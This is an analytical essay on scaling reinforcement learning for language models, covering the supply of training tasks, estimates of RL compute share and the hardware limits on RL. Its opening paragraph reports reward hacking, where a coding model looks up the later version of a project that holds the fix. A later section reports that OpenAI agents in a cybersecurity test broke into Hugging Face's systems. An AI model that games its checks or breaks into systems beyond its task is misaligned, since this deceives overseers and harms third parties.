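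Better evidence of a shortage comes from people who make the tasks. One founder told Barber and Denain that experts are fairly easy to find, but managing them and controlling quality are hard. Contractors may hand the work to a language model, and many website copies are too buggy to train on. Another founder said only the difficulty of making enough tasks at the required quality limited the company's revenue. Task makers also have to test their checks repeatedly against reward hacking. In one known trick, a model given a coding task looks up the later version of the project that contains the fix.

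### Tasks that models write and check

The obvious reply is that models can do this work. a16z, a venture-capital firm that invested in the RL-environment company Deeptune, writes that data is becoming "increasingly, a compute problem". If that's right, a developer short of tasks needs more chips to make them, and the supply of chips again limits RL.

Coding has gone furthest in this direction. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, an automated pipeline that starts from about 450,000 proposed changes to projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A language model works out how to install each project. The pipeline keeps a task only if at least one test fails before the change, all the failing tests pass after it, and every test that passed before still passes. After this and other filters, 21,336 tasks remain, about 5% of the proposed changes. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model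 on 24,667 coding tasks extracted from GitHub.

Other pipelines start from less human work. In *Endless Terminals*, Gandhi, Garg and colleagues (2026) had models write command-line tasks, along with the software setup and tests, producing 3,255 tasks without human annotation. They used OpenAI's o3 to filter out tasks that seemed unsolvable. This works for training a model weaker than o3, but a developer training the strongest model has no stronger one to do the filtering, and risks discarding the difficult tasks it needs.

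Developers can get around this when making a problem is easier than solving it. SWE-smith, another method that Kourabi and Patel describe, has a model plant bugs in working code and keeps the bugs that make a test fail. The original code is a known solution, so the task can be harder than anything the model could solve. It's less clear how to do the same for a legal brief or a business plan.

Several experiments show that models can learn from generated tasks. *Agent-World* (2026) increased the number of generated environments from zero to 1,978, and the average score on four tests of tool use rose from 18.4% to 38.5%, with most of the improvement coming by 500 environments. *EnvFactory* (2026) found steady gains, with diminishing returns, for three small Qwen models as the number of environments rose from 50 to 85. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation* (2026) trained a Llama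 model with 8 billion parameters on either 25,000 real programming-contest problems or 20,000 generated ones of four kinds. After training on the generated problems, the model solved a larger share of coding problems within ten attempts and did better on mathematics, which neither set covered.

These results support the reply for small models, for which stronger models can write and check the tasks, but they are much weaker evidence about the strongest models. *EnvScaler* (2026) found that the benefit of RL in generated environments depended on the model, and that errors in the rewards misled smaller models more easily. Larger models may therefore cope better with imperfect tasks. Erdil and colleagues object that generated tasks tend to be less varied and to have weaker reward signals, so even a large number of them covers a narrow range.

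Aiming tasks at what a model can't yet do may help with variety. *EnvHarness* (2026) got better results from environments adapted to the model's weaknesses than from the same number generated without regard to the model. It stored the lessons as written skills for the model to look up and left the weights unchanged, so the advantage might not carry over to RL.

Screening tasks also takes compute. If a developer makes 64 attempts at each candidate and keeps one candidate in five, it generates 320 rollouts for each task it keeps. Generating a token takes about a quarter as much compute as generating it and training on it, so the screening uses about 25% more compute than one training pass over the task with 64 rollouts. This counts as research overhead, not RL compute, but it uses the same chips. A developer can spread the screening compute over more training by reusing the task.

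### Transfer to work without automatic checks

Developers would need far fewer tasks if skills learned in checkable domains carried over to other domains. Patel says developers are betting on this, expecting that training on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments will produce a general problem-solver. He considers it an open question whether they are right.

Patel sees one discouraging sign in Amodei's remark to him that a model trained on short contexts may do worse when it has to work with long ones. He asks how skills could carry over from office tasks to running a business if they don't even carry over from short tasks to long ones. He admits he may be reading too much into the remark. Tillman thinks some companies' models now keep improving beyond the lengths they were trained on, which also weakens the inference.

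Rane told Kantrowitz that some generalisation happens but has "fundamental limitations". A founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but that training on them transfers less well than training on other tasks. Rane and the founder both sell training tasks, and their customers would need fewer if training transferred better. Halluminate's own benchmark fits their view. In August 2026 it gave seven leading models 88 tasks from simulated company acquisitions, and the highest average score was 51%. The models often left out required changes or relied on information that later documents had replaced. But the low scores don't show how much RL on other tasks had helped.

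The gains that carried over from coding to mathematics, and from one kind of tool use to another, all come from domains with automatic checks. Where there are no such checks, developers can have a language model grade answers against a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain. Rubric grading extends RL to more kinds of office work, but it makes new domains depend on expert labour again, because people still write most rubrics, according to Kourabi and Patel.

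### What a shortage would do to the forecast

RL compute can grow for a while without new tasks. In the earlier example, RL on a million problems used 2% as much compute as pre-training. With the same million problems, going from 16 rollouts per problem to 64, and from 10,000 tokens per rollout to 120,000, would make RL use about as much compute as pre-training.

But a million problems is a lot. DeepSeek extracted 24,667 coding tasks, and the same model would have to go through all of them about 40 times to reach parity. ScaleRL also reused its problems, and the 7-billion-parameter model in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* tolerated 25 passes but overfit at 100. Forty passes might therefore be acceptable, but many more would probably waste compute.

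Whether tasks run short depends more on how fast RL compute grows than on how much is used. Erdil and colleagues cite an Epoch AI observation that models' transcripts are getting about five times longer each year. If training rollouts lengthen at that rate, a fixed number of tasks can absorb five times more RL compute each year. You's forecast assumed that RL compute was growing a thousandfold a year, so the other 200-fold would have to come from more tasks, more rollouts and passes, or larger models. After the catch-up, when RL compute grows only about fourfold a year, longer rollouts could absorb all the growth. Developers would still have to replace worn-out tasks with longer and harder ones, but wouldn't need a growing number of them. A shortage of tasks is therefore most likely to slow RL before it catches up.

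A developer short of good tasks could stop its RL runs early. RL compute would then level off below pre-training compute and catch up later than You expected, or not at all, even if chips were available. Epoch AI's account of GPT-5, in which OpenAI would have needed more data or experiments to scale post-training further, fits this case. The developer could also keep training on the same tasks after the model had little left to learn from them. RL compute would then catch up on schedule, but the model would improve little, and anyone who tracked only FLOP would think the scaling had succeeded.

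## How much training compute goes to reinforcement learning

RL compute should have matched or nearly matched pre-training compute by now, unless a shortage of tasks limited it. The figures below, for five models, are not enough to show whether it has.

| Model and developer | Date of figure | RL compute | Relative to pre-training | Basis | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning, Microsoft | May 2025 | 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | under 0.01% | Reported number of rollouts, length read off a graph | Right to within a few times |
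| Llama-Nemotron Ultra, Nvidia | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP | under 1% | Reported GPU-hours, assumed utilisation | Moderate, may be too high |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, first estimate | Early 2025 | 6 × 10²³ FLOP | about 20% | Assumed number of rollouts | Superseded |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from disclosed settings | 2025 | 0.6–2.4 × 10²² FLOP | 0.2–0.7% | Reported number of rollouts, assumed length | Right to within a few times |
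| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, in chip time | 2025 | about 100,000 GPU-hours | 3.75% | Reported GPU-hours | Fairly high |
| Grok 4, xAI | July 2025 | no figure | about 100% | Chart in the launch video | Low |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI | September 2026 | no figure | unknown | Only a chip count for the whole run | None |

The first two estimates come from You's work for Epoch AI. Microsoft reported 90 RL steps, each with 64 problems and 8 rollouts per problem, or about 46,000 rollouts. He guessed from a graph that rollouts averaged 10,000 tokens. Nvidia reported 140,000 hours on H100 chips, which he converted to FLOP by assuming 30% utilisation, a normal figure for large pre-training runs. RL may use the chips less efficiently, in which case the true number is lower. The pre-training figure in Nvidia's row is for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from which Nvidia derived its model.

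Neither model is a good guide to RL at the leading companies. Before RL, Microsoft fine-tuned Phi on reasoning written by o3-mini, and Nvidia fine-tuned Llama-Nemotron on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. Neither total includes the RL that other companies used to train o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1.

### The DeepSeek discrepancy

Ege Erdil made the estimate of 6 × 10²³ FLOP for Epoch AI soon after R1's release, when DeepSeek had not yet disclosed how many rollouts it used. He read about 8,000 steps and an average length of 4,000 tokens off the paper's charts. He borrowed the other two numbers, 1,024 questions per step and 64 rollouts per question, from DeepSeek's earlier work:

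8,000 × 1,024 × 64 × 4,000 ≈ 2.1 × 10¹² tokens

2.1 × 10¹² tokens × 37 × 10⁹ parameters × 8 ≈ 6 × 10²³ FLOP

Erdil named the batch size as his biggest uncertainty and suggested that it might make his result too high by a factor of two. The error was much larger, as his numbers imply 524 million rollouts, about 100 times the 5.3 million implied by the settings that DeepSeek later published in *DeepSeek-R1*.

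Only the average rollout length still has to be guessed. At 4,000 tokens per rollout and 8 FLOP per parameter per token, the run would have taken about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. At 10,000 tokens and 12 FLOP, which allows for the reference model and DeepSeek-V3's unusually expensive attention, it would have taken about 2.4 × 10²² FLOP. Even if every rollout had reached the length limit, the total would have been about 210 billion tokens, a tenth of Erdil's 2 trillion.

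GPU-hours provide a separate check. Khatri and colleagues give 100,000 hours on H800 chips for R1-Zero, which is 3.75% of the 2.66 million that Erdil calculated for pre-training. A third-party summary of *DeepSeek-R1* lists 101,000 hours for R1-Zero, 41,000 for R1 and 5,000 for producing fine-tuning data. At the peak speed that Erdil assumed for these chips, 101,000 hours could deliver at most 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP, so his estimate for the RL run would have required more than 100% utilisation.

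So the batch size explains most of the disagreement, and the rest comes from whether compute is counted in GPU-hours or operations. If RL took 3.75% as many GPU-hours as pre-training but only 0.2–0.7% as many operations, it ran at about 1–4% of the chips' peak speed, compared with 23% for pre-training. Erdil had dismissed a rate of 5% as unrealistically low. Some of the GPU-hours went to work that a count of operations leaves out. According to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the *Nature* version of DeepSeek's report, the program moved each model out of the chips' memory when its phase ended and reloaded it later.

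Erdil's cost estimate was much closer than his FLOP estimate. He estimated that turning V3 into R1 cost about $1 million. The training took 147,000 GPU-hours, which comes to $294,000 at his price of $2 per hour. He assumed far too many rollouts, but he also overestimated how efficiently RL would use the chips by assuming it would match pre-training, so the two errors partly cancelled.

The percentage also depends on which hours are attributed to R1, because DeepSeek used R1-Zero's outputs to help produce R1's first fine-tuning examples. R1's own 41,000 hours are 1.5% of pre-training, while counting everything gives 5.5%.

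These corrections change You's forecast, which started from 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Starting from 10²² instead widens the gap between RL and the largest training runs from 2.9 to 4.7 orders of magnitude. If RL compute grows tenfold every four months, it would catch up at the end of 2026 instead of around April. The implied figure for o3, which used about ten times as much compute as o1, falls from 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to 10²³. DeepSeek's RL compute was about a year away from matching its pre-training compute, rather than the three or four months the old figure suggested. All of these estimates still use R1 as a stand-in for o1.

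### The Grok 4 chart

Grok 4 is the only model in the table whose developer has suggested that RL compute caught up with pre-training compute. In its July 2025 launch video, xAI showed a chart in which the two looked about equal for Grok 4. If they were, xAI reached parity four months before the earliest date that You's assumptions allow.

It's unclear whether the chart measures operations or GPU-hours. If it shows equal operations, and Grok 4's pre-training was about as large as the 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP estimated for Grok 3, then RL also took more than 10²⁶ FLOP. But if it shows equal GPU-hours, and xAI's RL performed a tenth as many operations per GPU-hour as its pre-training, then RL took about a tenth as many operations overall. DeepSeek's figures make a difference of that size plausible, although xAI's software may have been much better. xAI also had a commercial reason to make its RL effort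 look large.

Chip time is a more relevant measure than operations for the argument about the supply of computers, because a company can run short of GPU-hours to move into RL while RL still accounts for a small share of operations. Better software would then add operations only until utilisation was about as high as in pre-training.

In October 2025 Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were using almost as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. He was judging from outside the companies and gave no calculation.

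### OpenAI's statements in 2026

OpenAI's announcements in August and September 2026 indicate that it was still scaling up RL, but they don't give the size of its RL runs. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In response, OpenAI paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its "largest planned frontier RL run" on hold while it continued smaller ones. It announced this on 18 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted a large frontier RL run, apparently the same one, on 28 August. It had held back its larger RL runs for future versions of Astra until it met new safety and security requirements.

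OpenAI described the delay as slowing "the pace of scaling", so it presumably still expected more RL compute to be worthwhile. "Largest planned" compares the run only with OpenAI's other RL plans, and the company gave no FLOP figure, number of GPU-hours or comparison with pre-training. For those weeks, the security of the training environment held back its biggest RL run, a constraint that none of the main forecasts considers.

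The figures for Astra aren't enough to calculate RL's share of its training compute either. Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the model came from OpenAI's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs. At H100 speed and 30% utilisation, that many chips would perform about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP a month. Newer chips would perform more, and chips running RL at DeepSeek's utilisation would perform far less. Calculating RL's share would require the type of chip, the length of the run and the time spent on each stage.

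RL's share of training compute also depends on whether the RL for future versions is counted. If OpenAI reuses Astra's pre-training for those versions, RL compute accumulates on the same base. Four successive versions that each added RL equal to 30% of pre-training compute would bring the RL total to 120% of it.

Even a published RL total wouldn't show how the compute was divided among generation, updates and scoring. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) studied this division by running GRPO on small Qwen models with several kinds of reward. When simple rules scored the answers, the highest-reward runs of their 3-billion-parameter model spent about 72% of compute on updates. When a 7-billion-parameter model scored the reasoning, updates took about 44%, partly because scoring used so much compute. A company that relies on large models as judges could therefore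 report a large RL total and get less learning from it. The experiments don't establish which division is best, though. On 500 test problems, the best accuracies with the different rewards were all between 69.8% and 71.4%.

### Whether equal shares are best

Parity is where RL's growth has to slow, but that doesn't make it the best place to stop. A simple model shows what the best division depends on. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget to divide between pre-training compute P and RL compute R, and the model's score is

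score = p × log₁₀(P) + r × log₁₀(R)

where p and r are the gains from a tenfold increase in each. A little extra compute then adds to the score in proportion to p ÷ P in pre-training and r ÷ R in RL. The best division makes these equal, so

best RL share = r ÷ (p + r)

Splitting compute equally between pre-training and RL is best only if a tenfold increase in compute brings the same gain in both stages. Ord estimated that RL needs three times as many orders of magnitude of extra compute as pre-training for the same gain, which would make the best RL share 25%. His critic's guess of 1.5 to 2 times as many would make it 33–40%.

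In this model, the best share is the same at every budget. A developer that followed Ord's estimate would increase RL compute to a third of pre-training compute, then increase both at the same rate. RL compute would stay below pre-training compute even if there were plenty of chips and tasks. But the model treats the two stages as independent, whereas a better pre-trained language model also learns more from RL.

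### The chess experiments

Shen and colleagues measured that interaction in July 2026. They chose chess because a program can check every move and the models are small enough for a team to repeat the whole training process many times. They pre-trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the next token in human games from the website Lichess. Each move was four tokens long, and the vocabulary had 81 tokens.

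The team then fine-tuned the models to write out several possible continuations before choosing one, and ran GRPO on chess puzzles. A rollout earned a reward only if every move in it matched the solution. The RL experiments covered 36 combinations of model size and amount of pre-training, using four sizes from 20 to 680 million parameters.

Pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen games, turned out to be a very good predictor of the success rate after RL. With RL compute held at 10¹⁶ FLOP, ranking the models by loss nearly reproduced their ranking by success rate, with a correlation of 0.93. At 10²⁰ FLOP the correlation was 0.99. More pre-training also made RL itself work faster. The team put both effects into one joint law:

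R(C, N, T) = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

C is RL compute, N the number of parameters, T the number of pre-training tokens and L the pre-training loss. C_ref is a fixed reference level, 10²⁰ FLOP. The function f gives the success rate at that level:

f(L) ≈ 0.031 + 130 × e^(−12.85 × L)

On this curve, reducing the loss from 0.55 to 0.50 raises the success rate on puzzles of intermediate difficulty from about 14% to 24%. The function g is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute, and it rises linearly with the logarithms of T and N. In the team's fits, ten times as many pre-training tokens added 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points to that gain, while ten times as many parameters added 0.4 to 1.4 points.

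The team used the law to predict the results of about 400 ways of splitting each compute budget between pre-training and RL, then looked for the best split. In the actual runs of the 20-million-parameter model, RL's share of compute in the best results rose from 5% at low budgets to 32% at high ones. Extra RL couldn't make up for a weak starting model at low budgets, but as budgets grew, further pre-training added less and RL became the better use of compute. The law predicts that the best RL share is about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model and 28% for a 680-million-parameter model. The best recipes used about the normal number of tokens for their pre-training compute, rather than cutting pre-training short to make room for RL.

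These shares apply to a model that gets one attempt per puzzle. When models had 16 attempts and needed only one success, RL helped the larger ones little or not at all, and more pre-training was often a better use of compute. On hard puzzles, RL sometimes raised the probability of correct moves that had been very unlikely, but it also reinforced wrong moves that were already likely. A developer that plans to run many attempts per question may therefore want a smaller RL share than one that needs the first answer to be right.

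### Extrapolating to the largest runs

The experiments don't justify concluding that an equal division is natural for the largest models. Extending the rise from 20% to 28% with a straight line, plotted against the logarithm of model size, would give about 43% at 100 billion parameters and 50% at a trillion.

The study's exponents don't support it either, because they describe pre-training loss and not the RL share:

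L(N, T) = E + A ÷ N^0.40 + B ÷ T^0.68

The team fitted the exponents as 0.401 ± 0.040 for parameters and 0.679 ± 0.029 for tokens. The first is close to the value of about 0.34 that they quote for language models, but the second is more than twice the language value of about 0.28. In chess, a tenfold increase in tokens therefore removes 79% of the part of the loss that more data can remove, compared with about 48% in language. After two tenfold increases, about 4% of that part remains in chess and about 28% in language. The gains from pre-training on more chess games thus run out sooner, so it is probably worth moving to RL sooner than in language.

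The predictions also stop at a total budget of 10²¹ FLOP, and Grok 3 took roughly 460,000 times as much. When Shen and colleagues predicted the 680-million-parameter runs from the smaller models alone, the typical error was 4.8 percentage points. Near the best division of compute, a whole range of RL shares comes within half a point of the maximum predicted success rate, so a 4.8-point error could easily hide the best share for a much larger model. They do find that the whole range moves upwards as the budget grows, so the direction of the trend is more reliable than the percentages.

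The joint law is also linear in the logarithm of RL compute, so it has no ceiling, and it doesn't account for running out of tasks. Shen and colleagues trained on 62,300 RL puzzles, and their longest runs went through the set about 20 times. A developer that had to repeat its tasks much more often would probably do better to stop RL earlier and use the compute for pre-training.

A smaller experiment with language supports part of the result. The team pre-trained a 1-billion-parameter model mostly on mathematical text and started RL from 14 points in pre-training, between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. Longer pre-training again led to faster improvement during RL and higher scores after it. But the experiment used only one model size and did not search over compute budgets, so it doesn't show what share of compute RL should get in language.

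All these shares count operations, not chip time. In the simple logarithmic model, r ÷ (p + r) is also the best share of GPU-hours, however inefficiently RL uses the chips. If each RL operation takes ten times as much chip time as a pre-training operation, a developer that gives RL 28% of its GPU-hours gets only about 4% of its operations from RL. If its engineers could make RL use chips as efficiently as pre-training does, its RL compute could grow several times over without more chips.

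## Why reinforcement learning is hard to spread over more chips

DeepSeek's RL ran at about 1–4% of its chips' peak speed, compared with 23% for its pre-training. Some of that gap came from immature software. But unlike in pre-training, the model also has to write its own training data one token at a time, and each update depends on rollouts that can take minutes or hours to finish. Doubling the chips in an RL run can therefore produce much less than twice the training.

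### Arithmetic units waiting for memory

A chip stores a model's weights in memory and must move them to its arithmetic units to use them. According to Baseten's *2.4 Calculating Inference Bottlenecks*, an Nvidia H100 can perform 989 × 10¹² FLOP per second at 16-bit precision but can read only 3.35 × 10¹² bytes per second from memory. To use its full arithmetic capacity, it has to perform about 295 FLOP for every byte it reads.

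A forward pass performs 2 FLOP per weight for each token, and each weight occupies 2 bytes. A chip that generates a single rollout reads every weight to produce one token, so it performs 1 FLOP per byte and uses about 0.3% of its arithmetic capacity. With 256 rollouts in a batch, it reads each weight once and uses it for 256 tokens, which raises the rate to 256 FLOP per byte, or 87% of capacity. Pre-training easily reaches this range because the text already exists, so it can process thousands of tokens at once.

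The 256 figure is too optimistic for real rollouts because each rollout has its own KV cache, a store of intermediate results for all its earlier tokens. The chip reads the whole cache for each new token and can't share it between rollouts. For Llama 2 13B, an older Meta model, the weights take 26 GB and the cache for a rollout of 8,192 tokens takes 6.7 GB, according to *All About Transformer Inference* in How To Scale Your Model. The table adds the caches to the calculation.

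| What the chip reads for each token | FLOP per byte, 1 rollout | FLOP per byte, 256 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 1 | 256 |
| Weights and caches | 1 | 5 |
| Weights and caches a fifth of the size | 1 | 23 |

Newer models have smaller caches, as in the last row, but their rollouts are often much longer, and the cache grows with every token. The caches also have to fit in memory. At the original size, 256 of them would take 1.7 TB, which exceeds the combined memory of 20 H100s.

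Extra chips can hold more caches and so run more rollouts at once, but they do less to speed up any single rollout. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* calculates that an H100 takes about 24 milliseconds to read its full memory, which limits it to about 42 tokens per second for each rollout. At that speed, a rollout of 32,000 tokens takes 13 minutes and one of 1.5 million tokens takes 10 hours. Splitting the model over more chips speeds up each rollout because each chip reads fewer of the weights, but only until network delays between the chips start to dominate.

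### Waiting for rollouts, environments and weights

In synchronous training, the program generates a batch of rollouts, waits for all of them to finish, updates the weights, copies the new weights to the generating chips and starts again. *RollPacker* (2025), which presents a scheduling system for RL, attributes much of the chips' idle time to uneven rollout lengths. In its experiments, the longest response in a batch was 25–32 times as long as the typical one. *Seer* (2025) finds that the last few long rollouts can take up nearly half of generation time.

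Generation takes up most of the time in each training step. *DORA* (2026), by Hu, Liu and colleagues at Meituan, a Chinese developer of large models, puts the share at 50–80%, while *APRIL* (2025) puts it at more than 90%. Hu and colleagues point out that adding compute can't shorten the longest rollouts, because memory speed limits how fast they can be generated. Discarding those rollouts would save time, but Hu and colleagues think they contain the most valuable reasoning, and dropping them would bias training towards short answers.

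Tasks that involve tools add another delay. Patel and AJ (2025) note in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* that most environments run on servers without GPUs, and that computer-use tasks often last several hours. Each rollout needs at least one sandbox, an isolated computer in which the model can run code. In *RL Systems Mind the Gap*, Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026) tried to run 960 rollouts at once, but this exceeded the limits of their account with the sandbox provider, and some sandboxes took an hour to start. They cut the number of rollouts to 96, which made generation inefficient. After the provider raised the limit, large numbers of sandboxes ran reliably.

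This problem can mostly be solved with money and engineering. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, trained its Composer 2 model using sandbox clusters that each manage hundreds of thousands of sandboxes and can start more than 500 a second, according to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026).

Copying weights no longer looks like a serious obstacle. A trillion-parameter model takes up 2 TB at 16-bit precision, and the generating chips need a new copy after every update. *ROSE* (2026) reports that a transfer between clusters can take up to 145 seconds even over InfiniBand, a fast type of network. But *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) cites a system from the Chinese developer Moonshot that updates a model of this size across thousands of GPUs in about 20 seconds. Developers can also send only the changes to the weights. Each RL update changes the model so little that Cursor could compress the changes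 to a few gigabytes.

### Learning from an older version of the model

Asynchronous training avoids much of the waiting by running generation and updates at the same time. The drawback is that the model has changed by the time a rollout reaches the trainer, the chips that update the weights. A rollout's staleness is the number of updates the trainer has made since the model version that generated it.

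Programs correct for staleness using the ratio of a token's probability under the current model to its probability under the version that generated it. A token that has become twice as likely counts double. Over a long rollout, small changes multiply. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 1% more likely, the whole sequence has become about 21,000 times more likely. GRPO avoids such extreme numbers by treating each token separately and capping its influence, but this makes the correction approximate.

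Developers therefore limit how stale a rollout can be. A tight limit leaves the trainer idle until long rollouts finish. With a loose limit, the ratios become more variable and learning can become unstable, according to AI Engineer's summary of a 2025 talk. Hu and colleagues compared limits of one and three versions over 100 training steps. Both runs stayed close to synchronous training, but the run with the looser limit learned somewhat more slowly. Khatri and colleagues found that a limit of eight worked best in their set-up, so modest staleness seems to do little harm, at least for mathematics.

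A developer also has to decide what happens to unfinished rollouts when new weights arrive. Cursor switches them to the new weights partway through, so the later tokens are less stale. The cache computed with the old weights no longer matches the new ones, and some systems, such as the one in *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), clear it at every update and process the earlier tokens again. Hu and colleagues instead keep several versions of the model running and let each rollout finish under the version that started it. Their system can then move a cache between chips without recomputing it, which cut generation time by 9% in one test.

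Pausing a coding rollout and resuming it after a model update forces the new version of the model to continue from files that the old version left half edited, a situation it might never have created itself. Chen and colleagues suspect that this contributed to the low success rate in one of their runs.

Researchers disagree about how far developers have moved to asynchronous training. Chen and colleagues consider synchronous training too wasteful at scale and describe an asynchronous method as the open-source standard. A month later, *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still described most large-scale implementations as synchronous. *Seer* had reported in 2025 that many practitioners preferred synchronous training because models learn more reliably with it.

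### The serial limit

Suppose a training run lasts 90 days, or 2,160 hours, and each batch includes rollouts that take 10 hours. If every update has to wait for rollouts from the latest version of the model, the run has time for at most 2,160 ÷ 10 = 216 updates. The real number would be lower, because the updates take time too. A developer with ten times as many chips could generate ten times as many rollouts for each update, but would still get at most 216 updates.

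Overlapping the rollouts relaxes the limit. If the trainer accepts rollouts up to k versions old, it can make k more updates while a long rollout is running, so

maximum updates = (k + 1) × run time ÷ rollout time

| Greatest staleness allowed (k) | Maximum updates in 90 days | Time between updates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fully sequential) | 216 | 10 hours |
| 1 | 432 | 5 hours |
| 3 | 864 | 2.5 hours |
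| 8 | 1,944 | 67 minutes |
| 16 | 3,672 | 35 minutes |

The longest ScaleRL run made 7,400 updates. To make as many in 90 days with 10-hour rollouts, the trainer would have to accept rollouts 34 model versions old, about twice the limit of 16 that Chen and colleagues used in two of their experiments.

Staleness is less severe if only a few rollouts take 10 hours. With the spread that *RollPacker* found, the typical rollout in such a batch would take about 20 minutes, and the trainer could use it almost fresh. Only the longest rollouts would be very stale. But if developers move to tasks on which most rollouts take hours, most rollouts would be stale.

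Larger batches could in principle make up for fewer updates, since each update would learn from more rollouts, but the ScaleRL results suggest they may not. A batch 2.7 times as large needed 4.3 times as many GPU-hours to reach the midpoint, so if GPU-hours per rollout stayed about the same, it also needed more updates to get there. The larger batch had a higher ceiling, so the extra chips would have allowed a better final result, but they wouldn't have made the run faster.

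Faster generation helps more directly. In speculative decoding, a method that uses less compute, such as a small model, predicts several tokens ahead, and the large model checks them all in one pass. Epoch AI finds that this can double generation speed at the same cost, which would raise the sequential limit from 216 updates to 432. It doesn't shorten the hours a rollout spends waiting for software tests or web pages.

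### Larger shared memory

Newer hardware eases the memory limits, especially for very large models. Nesov argues in his forum posts, *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, that the important quantity is the total memory of the chips joined by the fastest links. In Nvidia's older servers, 8 chips share 0.6–1.4 TB, while the 72 chips in an NVL72 rack share 14 or 20 TB, depending on the version.

A model with a trillion parameters stored at 8 bits each has 1 TB of weights. If its cache needs 100 kB per token, a rollout of 100,000 tokens needs 10 GB of cache. An older server with 1.4 TB of memory has room for the weights and 40 such rollouts, or 5 per chip. A rack with 14 TB has room for the weights and 1,300 rollouts, or 18 per chip, so each reading of the weights serves far more rollouts. This matters even more for mixture-of-experts models, because a small batch leaves most parts of the network with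 very few tokens to process.

Nesov also connects the hardware to the serial limit, since slow generation on old machines leaves time for fewer updates in a few months. He puts the memory speed of a GB300, the chip in the 20 TB rack, at 8 TB per second, about 2.4 times that of an H100. If a rollout took 10 hours on an H100, all of it spent reading memory, it would take about 4.2 hours on a GB300 with the same amount to read per chip. A 90-day run could then fit about 515 sequential updates.

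Someone replying to Nesov doubts that shared memory is so important, because DeepSeek ran its V3 model efficiently on 320 GPUs spread over 40 servers. Good software can evidently join small servers together, though V3 is smaller than the models Nesov has in mind. The newer machines also don't solve the problem of uneven rollouts. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues on GB300 chips, the trainer was still idle 30–60% of the time, and one rollout took more than two hours.

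### Generation in scattered places

In one respect, RL is easier to spread out than pre-training, because rollouts don't depend on one another. The machines generating them only need to receive new weights and send back text. A batch of 512 rollouts with 10,000 tokens each is about 40 MB, assuming 8 bytes in total for each token and its probability. In pre-training, chips have to combine their weight changes at every step, so developers usually keep them close together on a very fast network.

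Cursor took advantage of this when it trained Composer 2. Its GPUs were in three regions, and it generated rollouts in the US and Europe, sending the compressed weight changes through ordinary cloud storage. In *TensorHub*'s (2026) experiments, the trainer and the generating chips were in separate data centres. The first group of generating chips waited 2.5 seconds for the weights to arrive over the slow link between the data centres, and the others copied them within their own data centre in under half a second. A whole training step took 68 seconds, so the distance added little time.

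How updates are sent matters more as the number of sites grows. *NeMo-DCR* (2026) explains that traffic between clusters grows with the number of generating machines if each one downloads its own copy of an update from central storage. If the machines pass the update along to one another, it has to cross between clusters only once.

Because generation can be scattered, developers can also use chips for it that they could not use for pre-training. A company needs enough inference chips for its busiest hours, so some are idle at other times. *ROSE* describes a system that runs rollouts on these idle chips without slowing responses to customers. Patel and AJ report that at least one leading developer already uses idle inference chips to produce training data. Generation can use most of the chips in an RL run, so a developer can move much of the run elsewhere. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments,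 generation used 192 of 256 chips.

Older chips are less useful for long rollouts. They can still generate many in parallel, but each one takes longer, so the model being trained has changed more by the time it finishes. A developer would do better to give older chips short tasks and keep long tasks for its fastest chips.

### The return on doubling the chips

Chen and colleagues report some of the few public measurements of whole RL systems. In their run with 256 GPUs, the trainer used 10.5% of its chips' peak speed and spent 30% of the time waiting. The system discarded 60% of the rollouts it started, because it launched extra ones and stopped as soon as enough had finished. In another run, with 128 chips for training and 128 for generating rollouts, the trainer waited 74% of the time, partly because the model got every attempt right on 55% of the problems and those rollouts provided no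 training signal.

In that second run, the trainer could process rollouts five times as fast as usable ones arrived, so a better division of the chips would have helped. If each side's output grew in proportion to its chips, and the model still fitted on the trainer's remaining chips, moving about 85 chips from the trainer to generation would have raised throughput by two-thirds. These experiments also used open-source software, and the leading companies may do better.

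Hu and colleagues more directly tested the effect of adding chips by training a 32-billion-parameter model on 64 and then 128 H800 chips. The utilisation figures below assume 8 FLOP per parameter per token and the H100's peak speed, which the H800 shares.

| Method | Tokens per second, 64 chips | Tokens per second, 128 chips | Gain from doubling | Utilisation, 64 → 128 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
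| Synchronous | about 14,100 | about 16,100 | 14% | 5.7% → 3.3% |
| DORA (asynchronous) | 23,327 | 34,135 | 46% | 9.4% → 6.9% |

So doubling the chips added very little to synchronous training, and asynchronous training achieved less than half of the ideal gain. On 64 chips, asynchronous training did cut the share of each step that the trainer sat idle waiting for rollouts from 65% to 12%. Meituan has since used DORA to train a model with about 500 billion parameters on thousands of chips, and reports that DORA runs two to four times as fast as synchronous training at that scale. That comparison uses the same number of chips for both methods, so it doesn't show how much adding more chips would help.

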